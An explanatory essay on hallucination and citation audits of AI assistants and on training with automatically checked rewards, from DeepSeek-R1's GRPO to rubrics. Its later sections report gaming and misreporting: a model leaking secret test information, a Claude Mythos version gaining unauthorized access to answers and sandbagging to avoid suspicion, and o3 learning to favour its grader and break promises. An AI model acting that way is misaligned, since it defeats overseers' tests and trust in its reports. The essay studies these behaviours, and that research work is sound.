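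OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) measures hallucinations in cases that users had flagged. It also tests the model with a broken search tool, under the heading of avoiding deceptive interactions with users. A model that has learned to support its answers with sources may invent them when it cannot search.

Users' votes suggest that search helps mainly with factual questions. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) entered Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in Chatbot Arena with and without search, and hid the citations so that voters could not tell which was which. In 544 contests, the version with search won 26%, the version without it won 28%, and the rest were ties. On factual questions, voters significantly preferred the version with search. On requests to edit or process text, they leaned toward the version without search, perhaps because that version used more lists and headings.

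### Legal research

One company that sells legal research tools said that retrieval was "eliminating" hallucinations, and another guaranteed "hallucination-free" legal citations. Magesh and Surani (2024) tested such claims in *Hallucination-Free?*, a preregistered study, which means they committed to their methods before collecting the results.

"Hallucination-Free? Assessing the Reliability of Leading AI Legal Research Tools" tested Lexis+ AI from LexisNexis and two tools from Thomson Reuters, Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. Each hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time. All three did better than GPT-4 used as a general chatbot, so retrieval helped, but lawyers would still encounter errors often. If errors are independent, someone who asks five questions has a 61% chance of getting at least one hallucination at the lower rate and 86% at the higher rate.

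These figures are for products from 2024, and newer models may do better, but the figures show that a specialized legal database does not by itself prevent errors.

### News answers in 18 countries

One of the largest audits of AI answers about the news is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. Journalists then rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, editorializing and whether they separated fact from opinion.

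They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common (31% of answers), followed by inaccuracies (20%) and missing context (14%).

| Assistant | Any significant problem | Significant sourcing problem |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

Gemini raised the overall rate considerably, as the other three assistants averaged about 34%. The assistants also showed signs of progress. The BBC's own evaluators found significant problems in 37% of answers this time, down from 51% in an earlier round.

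Excluding problems with sourcing, the assistants did worst on stories that were changing quickly. Journalists found significant problems in 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake, but in only 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. Fresh information is one of the main reasons to search the web, but early reports of a disaster contradict each other and soon go out of date, so a model that retrieves several of them still has to work out which is current.

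The study's design probably made the sourcing figures worse than ordinary users would see. Each prompt asked the assistant to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, and the study suggests this may have led Gemini to write phrases such as "according to CBC News" without a CBC link. The broadcasters also have a stake in the result. They compete with AI companies for readers, and Canada's CBC/Radio-Canada is one of several media companies suing OpenAI over copyright.

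Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) reports that the EBU was still relying on these figures when it called for stricter rules in July 2026. By then, 10% of people in a large international survey were using chatbots for news, up from 7% a year earlier.

Two smaller audits offer newer evidence. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Many answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the central falsehood behind the most sensitive questions. But some answers presented outdated information as current, or gave the rules for one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere.

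*AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) reports a test by the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, using queries based on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. Chatbots mostly debunked the stories and did better than search engines, while the AI summaries that appear above search results did worse. Both kinds of AI product can draw on the web, so the outcome seems to depend on how a product selects and uses its sources.

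### Missing, bad and unsupportive sources

"Sourcing problem" covers several faults that call for different remedies. The examples below come from the EBU and BBC study.

| Fault | Example | How a reader could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Missing source | 42% of Gemini's answers had no link to a specific page | Look for a link |
| Bad source | ChatGPT and Copilot cited a site that Czech military intelligence had linked to Russian disinformation | Know the site's reputation |
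| Source that doesn't support the claim | ChatGPT gave figures for China's exports, many of which were in neither of the pages it cited | Read the page |

A missing source is the easiest fault to detect. Software can also catch the invented links that several assistants produced, and GopherCite's constraint similarly ruled out invented quotations.

Recognizing a bad source takes judgment, partly because a source can suit one purpose and not another. The Kremlin's website is a reasonable source for the Russian government's position but a poor one for a neutral history of Vladimir Putin's presidency. Perplexity used a satirical column to support the claim that arriving at a left-wing family dinner in a Tesla can provoke hostility, without mentioning that the column was satire. Such a citation would mislead the reader even if the link and attribution were correct.

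Citations that don't support the claim take more work to find than other faults, because someone has to open the page and compare it with the answer. Finland's public broadcaster, Yle, called these "ceremonial citations". In one case, Perplexity found nothing on a Georgian broadcaster's website about whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, and concluded that, according to the broadcaster, he had not.

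Long lists of sources make checking even harder. Perplexity listed nine pages from the Belgian broadcaster VRT under an answer about renaming the Gulf of Mexico, but referred to only three of them. The others included an article about first-class train seats and a 2012 report on a mumps outbreak. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* compared eight AI search engines and concluded that all were bad at citing news.

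### People reward citations they don't check

If raters penalized these faults, preference training would reduce them. The evidence suggests that people often don't notice.

Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, had people judge answers from four AI search engines. The researchers measured citation recall, the share of statements that the citations fully support, and citation precision, the share of citations that support the statement they are attached to. An answer with ten statements and eight citations has 60% recall and 75% precision if six of the citations each fully support a different statement and the other two support none.

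The answers seemed fluent and useful, but they often contained unsupported statements and inaccurate citations. Systems whose answers seemed more useful also tended to have lower citation precision. Liu and colleagues suspect that some systems copied or closely paraphrased web pages, which made their citations accurate but their answers less helpful. If they are right, people preferred answers that combined and adapted information, not bad citations as such, but a system is more likely to go beyond its sources when it writes that kind of answer. The comparison covered only four systems, which is too few to settle the matter.

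Miroyan and colleagues had far more data. Their Search Arena, a section of Chatbot Arena for models with web access, collected about 12,000 votes on 13 models between March and May 2025. They added the number of citations to the same kind of regression Chatbot Arena uses for style, and found that answers with more citations won more often.

To test whether citation quality mattered, the researchers used a language model to compare each cited page with the claim it was attached to in about 800 conversations. The coefficient was 0.29 for citations that supported the claim and 0.27 for irrelevant ones. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect. If the researchers standardized these features, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation higher in either supporting or irrelevant citations beats an otherwise equal answer about 57% of the time.

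Preference training could magnify this. Suppose 30% of a model's answers have that many extra irrelevant citations but otherwise match the rest. A reward gap of 0.27 at β = 0.2 would raise their share to about 62%. Useful citations would become more common too, but the reward would barely favor them over irrelevant ones. Miroyan and colleagues did not train a model on these votes, so this is only what the formula predicts.

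The results are correlations, and longer answers usually have room for more citations of every kind, so the familiar preference for longer answers may explain part of the effect. The citations classed as irrelevant also included pages loosely related to a claim and pages from which the model inferred slightly too much. A voter might reasonably find some of those pages useful.

Voters also tended to favor answers that cited technology sites, community blogs and social media, and to vote against answers that cited Wikipedia. Miroyan and colleagues suggest that Wikipedia articles are often too broad for the question or not recent enough. A model trained on these votes might still learn to cite a blog when an encyclopedia would be more reliable.

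Ordinary users probably check sources even less than raters do. Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. The rest can only take a citation as a sign that the answer is trustworthy, and they can't tell an irrelevant citation from a good one.

### Rating the evidence separately

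Developers could have raters judge an answer and its evidence separately instead of using a single vote for both. Menick and colleagues asked raters whether the quotation supported the claim and trained the reward model to predict that judgment along with the preference. Showing the quotation on the screen helped because raters did not have to open a web page and search it. Miroyan and colleagues propose combining votes with separate measures of factual accuracy and of whether citations match their claims. Software can do some of this checking, such as confirming that a link exists or that a quotation is exact.

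None of these checks would catch a model that quotes real, relevant passages and leaves out the evidence on the other side. The WebGPT and GopherCite papers both suggest debate, in which one model looks for evidence against another's claim. It is unclear how much this would help, since showing raters two opposing arguments made no detectable difference in Google DeepMind's later fact-checking experiment.

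## DeepSeek-R1 and its successors: rewards from automatic checks

Software can confirm that a quotation matches its source, but it usually can't determine whether an answer is right. Mathematics and programming are partial exceptions, because a program can compare a final number with the known solution or run code to test whether it works. A reward based on such a check is called a verifiable reward. It replaces both the rater's vote and the reward model that predicts that vote.

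### The same formula with a different reward

*SmolTulu* (2024) traces the idea of training with automatically checked rewards to STaR, a 2022 method that taught a model mathematics from its own reasoning. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" and used the method as the last stage in training the Tülu 3 models, after demonstrations and preference ratings. According to Lambert, this stage used only about 10,000 prompts, and people now see it as a precursor of reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1.

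Training has the same objective as RLHF, including the KL penalty, but in the version that *DéjàQ* (2026) sets out, the reward is 1 if the answer passes and 0 if it fails. The exact solution multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^(1/β), which is 148 at β = 0.2. A model that was right 1% of the time before training would be right 60% of the time afterward.

In the earlier example with votes, swapping the labels "correct" and "wrong" made no difference to training. Here the labels are the reward, so the answer key has to be right.

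As with RLHF, training can reward a correct answer only if the model produces one. If each attempt has a 1% chance of being right, 16 attempts include a correct one only about 15% of the time.

### Four answers to one question

The Chinese company DeepSeek used rewards from automatic checks on a large scale (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025, *DeepSeek-R1*). Its researchers trained a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, without any demonstrations, because they suspected that human solutions would limit what the model could discover. They called the result R1-Zero.

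Their training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each answer's reward with the average reward for a group of answers to the same question. R1-Zero's groups had 16 answers, but this example uses four. Suppose the question is 17 × 24, which equals 408.

1. The model writes four solutions, which end in 398, 408, 428 and 418.
2. A program compares each final number with 408 and gives rewards of 0, 1, 0 and 0.
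3. The group's average reward is 0.25, and the standard deviation is 0.43.
4. Each solution gets an "advantage", which is its reward minus the average, divided by the standard deviation. This is +1.73 for the correct solution and −0.58 for each of the others.
5. Training makes the steps of the correct solution more likely and those of the other three less likely, with a limit on how far one update can go.

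If three of the four solutions had been correct, each correct one would have had an advantage of only +0.58, and the wrong one would have had −1.73. A correct solution therefore counts for more when few of the others are correct. If all four are right or all four are wrong, there is no difference to learn from, so the most useful problems are those the model solves only some of the time.

An older algorithm, which OpenAI used for InstructGPT, needs a second network, usually about as large as the model itself, to estimate how much reward to expect. Using the group average as the estimate makes this second network unnecessary.

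R1-Zero also earned a reward for putting its reasoning and its answer in the required format, but no reward depended on the content of the reasoning. Guo and colleagues avoided reward models at this stage because they had seen models exploit them during large-scale training.

On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. It reached 86.7% when the researchers took the most common of 16 answers to each problem. Its solutions grew much longer, and it began to recheck its steps and try other approaches without being shown how. Guo and colleagues think the base model could already produce plausible solutions because it had been trained on a lot of mathematics and code, and that reinforcement learning then selected the good ones.

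The KL penalty did little to hold the model near its starting point. Its weight was only 0.001, and every 400 steps the researchers replaced the reference model (the "starting model" in the formula) with the latest version.

### Where R1 still used preferences

R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese, and the model did poorly at tasks such as writing. To build R1, the researchers first trained the base model on a few thousand conversational examples of reasoning. They then ran more reinforcement learning, with an extra reward for staying in one language. The language reward slightly lowered performance, but they kept it because people found the results more readable. They then trained the model on another round of demonstrations and ran a final stage of reinforcement learning that combined automatic checks with preference rewards.

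The preference rewards were for general requests, where no program could decide which answer was better. The researchers used them only in the last 400 of that stage's 1,700 steps, because they found that using them for longer could lead to reward hacking. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, a 2024 survey since updated to cover R1, adds that such rewards were feasible only once the earlier stages had secured the model's reasoning.

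Most of these preferences came from DeepSeek-V3 rather than directly from people. It compared two answers to each prompt four times, in random order, and the researchers trained a reward model for helpfulness on the 66,000 clearest pairs. They kept the winning and losing answers similar in length to avoid rewarding length. They trained a separate reward model on 106,000 answers marked safe or unsafe.

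| Test | What decides the score | R1-Zero | Before the final stage | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Known answers | 77.9 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | Known answers | 30.3 | 24.9 | 30.1 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | AI judge | 24.7 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| ArenaHard | AI judge | 53.6 | 75.6 | 92.3 |

The final stage raised the scores from AI judges far more than it raised the mathematics score. Some of the gain on ArenaHard may come from training on that kind of judge's preferences, since DeepSeek-V3 made the training comparisons using ArenaHard's own prompt format. R1 recalled facts no better than R1-Zero, despite its additional training.

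### Tools and checks

R1's training used a compiler and test suites to check answers after R1 had written them. The results went into the reward, so they affected only later answers. R1 could not run code, search the web or use a calculator while answering, so it had no tool results to use in the answer it was writing.

Suppose someone asks for 48,271 × 9,364. Raters who compare two nine-digit answers by eye may choose the one with neater working. A model with a calculator can use it to get 452,009,644. A model without one can still benefit from training in which a program checks thousands of its answers against the correct ones. This will reinforce good habits, such as writing out every step, but the model may still make a mistake on the next problem.

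In both cases, a computed result replaces an impression, but only for the part the machine computes. If a model misreads a word problem and multiplies the wrong numbers, the calculator will multiply them correctly, but the answer to the problem will still be wrong. A training check on the final answer would catch that mistake.

Coding agents use both. They run their code, read the error messages and revise, and then a set of tests decides the reward.

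### Mathematics and software in late 2026

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of research-level mathematics, and had already helped solve long-open problems. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, came in November 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, notes that the proof came via Claude and is written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

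Checking a proof in Lean is stricter than checking a final number, because a flawed argument can reach the right number but cannot pass Lean's check. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended.

Software engineering was slower to benefit, and Guo and colleagues had done little reinforcement learning on it because the tests took too long to run. By September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had completed about 95% of the tasks in preliminary runs of a benchmark from Ruby on Rails (2026), the project behind a popular toolkit for building websites. It did less well in the official run.

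Models can now also do research when experiments return a score. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), AI models and 24 human experts designed experiments for eight open-ended problems in AI research, and a separate coding agent carried out the models' designs. Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half the computing power to match the best expert attempt on each problem (an estimated 2.3-fold advantage, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37).

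These results don't show how much of the improvement came from automatic checks. OpenAI credits its model's performance to pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment work together. R1-Zero is clearer evidence, because its only training after the base model was reinforcement learning with automatic checks.

### Research proposals have no answer key

In TasteVal, the problem is set in advance and experiments show which ideas worked. Choosing what to study is harder to score, because nobody knows how the rejected project would have turned out. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could judge AI safety research proposals, in a field where progress often depends on forecasts about systems that don't exist yet.

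A Claude model wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5. Pairs of researchers then discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The benchmark uses only judgments that a researcher felt strongly confident about after discussion, and only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points. That left 92 pairs. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree with 77% of these choices, compared with 53% for preferences recorded before discussion.

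Claude Fable 5, the best model they tested, agreed with 60%, while Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance. Each score has a margin of error of roughly 10 points, so even Fable 5's result is barely distinguishable from guessing. Sarah Wang reported a rerun with newer models in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...* (November 2026). Two of them scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra below it. With so few pairs, a score slightly below chance doesn't necessarily mean that the model's judgment is worse than guessing.

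TASTE measures agreement with experts, and the experts could be wrong. A model would lose a point for recognizing a good project that they had all undervalued. People were also unusually sure about the pairs in TASTE, so they would probably agree less often on ordinary proposals.

*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave six models the research literature up to 2025 and compared their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but fell far behind on specific approaches. This comparison is closer to an automatic check, but it rewards predicting what a field will do, which may not be what the field ought to do. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found a similar division in political science. The newest models designed better studies than those a leading scholar had published, but mostly failed to choose better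 questions.

### What a check leaves out

A test suite covers only the cases somebody thought to include. Suppose 20% of a model's programs are correct, 20% pass every test but have a fault that no test covers, and 60% fail. Training at β = 0.2 raises the share that pass from 40% to 99%. Correct programs and programs with hidden faults each rise from 20% to about 49.5%. The model is much better than before, but the tests miss nearly all its remaining mistakes. Much the same happened when Wen and colleagues rewarded programs for passing only two easy tests.

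Code can also pass the checks without being written as intended. The Rails project runs a second benchmark in which each task calls for a particular built-in feature. A model can often pass by writing its own replacement for the feature, which leaves more code to maintain. Fable 5.1 used the intended feature in 41% of cases, the highest score so far.

A model may also attack the check itself. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives two recent examples. In a test by the evaluator METR, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. A version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos gained unauthorized access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Developers can hide and isolate their tests,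 but more capable models are also better at getting around these barriers.

### Models that side with the grader

Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, investigated whether this training teaches a model to do whatever it expects its grader to reward. Ordinary behavior can't settle this, because a model that follows the grader and one that follows the developer act alike when the grader rewards what the developer wants.

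The researchers separated the two by changing what the model believed. They took saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run focused on capabilities, with no safety training. They trained one copy on thousands of invented documents in which the grader rewarded finishing a task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. A second copy's documents reversed those preferences. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

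| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward finishing | When the grader was said to reward honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

To test whether the late version was simply more easily influenced by documents of any kind, the researchers set various authorities against each other on harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the grader's influence grew during training. When neither authority was the grader, the results changed comparatively little.

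The released o3 had further training, so these figures don't describe the product people used. The effect also varied between tests. But the late version kept its promise 91% of the time when it expected honesty to be rewarded, so an evaluation that visibly rewards honesty could make such a model look more trustworthy than it is. In a separate test, an open OpenAI model trained to cheat on tests was far more sensitive to the grader's supposed wishes than the original model (a shift of 86 points, compared with 33).

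Reading a model's written reasoning catches only some of this. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of thinking about a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes in which neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned one. RLHF has a similar weakness, since a sycophantic model also gives its judge what the judge seems to want. Automatic checks remove the incentive to flatter, but the model still learns to satisfy whatever assigns the score.

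### Right answers with false details

A check on the final answer does not cover the rest of the solution. If a solution reaches the correct answer, 408, but credits the method to a mathematician who never existed, it earns the same reward as a solution that is accurate throughout.

This may be one reason that models that reasoned better were not always more factually accurate. According to OpenAI's 2025 system card for the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini, both invented facts about people more often than the earlier o1 did. The comparison doesn't identify the cause, because the models differed in more than one way.

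The increase was not inevitable. OpenAI's later model gpt-5-thinking made far fewer errors than o3 when both could browse the web. The news site Aigazine lists the error rates from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 system card, measured on prompts that resembled ordinary ChatGPT conversations.

| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with a major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
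| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

Progress was uneven, since GPT-5.1 did worse than GPT-5. An AI grader with web access labeled the errors, so any mistakes it shared with the models would not be counted. These prompts also don't single out questions about people. A model can do well on them and still guess when it lacks the information, as GPT-5.5 often did.

### Written rubrics

Most requests have no answer key, so developers have tried to break the judgment of an answer into smaller questions that a model can answer. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) calls the resulting rewards "semi-verifiable". Each prompt comes with a rubric, a list of criteria with positive or negative weights. A judge model decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and the reward combines the weights of the criteria it meets.

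Suppose someone asks whether to take ibuprofen with a blood thinner, and the rubric has three criteria:

- warns about bleeding: +5
- suggests asking a doctor or pharmacist: +3
- includes an invented statistic: −4

An answer that does all three scores 4, while an answer that only gives the warning scores 5. If the judge does not detect that the statistic is invented, the first answer scores 8 and outscores the second.

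*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* concludes that training is "robust to erroneous rewards". That is plausible for random errors. If a judge gets 10% of its verdicts wrong regardless of the answer, meeting a criterion raises the average reward by 80% as much as it should. In the formula, this has the same effect as raising β from 0.2 to 0.25, so training pushes the model in the same direction but somewhat less strongly. An error that always favors the same trick is more dangerous, because the model can learn the trick. The paper does not establish which errors lead to which results. It also measures success with a better judge applying criteria of the same kind, so it could not detect whether the rubric left out something important.

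### Rewards for factual accuracy

A factuality reward uses the same approach to check facts. Software splits an answer into separate claims, looks each one up and rewards the answer according to how many it can confirm. This can catch the invented mathematician, which a check on the final number would miss.

A reward based on automatic fact-checking depends on the fact-checker's accuracy. Google DeepMind's fact-checker was much less accurate on the claims where its confidence was lowest, which are often the claims on which a reward would be most useful.

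The developer must also decide how to combine the claims into one reward. Suppose one answer makes ten claims, eight of them true, and another makes two claims, both true. If the reward is the share of true claims, the short answer scores higher, 100% to 80%. If each true claim earns a point and each false one loses a point, the long answer scores higher, 6 to 2. At a penalty of three points for each false claim they tie, and with any larger penalty the short answer scores higher. Fact-checking cannot determine the right penalty, because that depends on how much completeness a reader would give up to avoid a mistake.

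### Who writes the rubric

Human preference therefore returns when someone writes the rubric. Raters under RLHF compare whole answers, and their votes don't reveal their reasons, whereas the rubric's writer states the reasons in advance and assigns a number to each. In the ibuprofen example, changing the penalty for an invented statistic from −4 to −2 would reverse the ranking of the two answers, even if the judge applied the rubric perfectly.

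A pharmacist hired to write the criteria can judge well whether the bleeding warning is correct, and in Coyne's terms that judgment is evidence about a fact. But two pharmacists might disagree, as the three psychiatrists did, about how much a missing warning should count against a clear and friendly answer, because that is partly a question of values. If the judge model's training included human ratings, its scores also reflect human preferences.

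Like a constitution, a rubric is easier to inspect than a large collection of votes. If a model trained on a rubric starts adding needless warnings to its answers, the developers can find the criterion responsible and change it.
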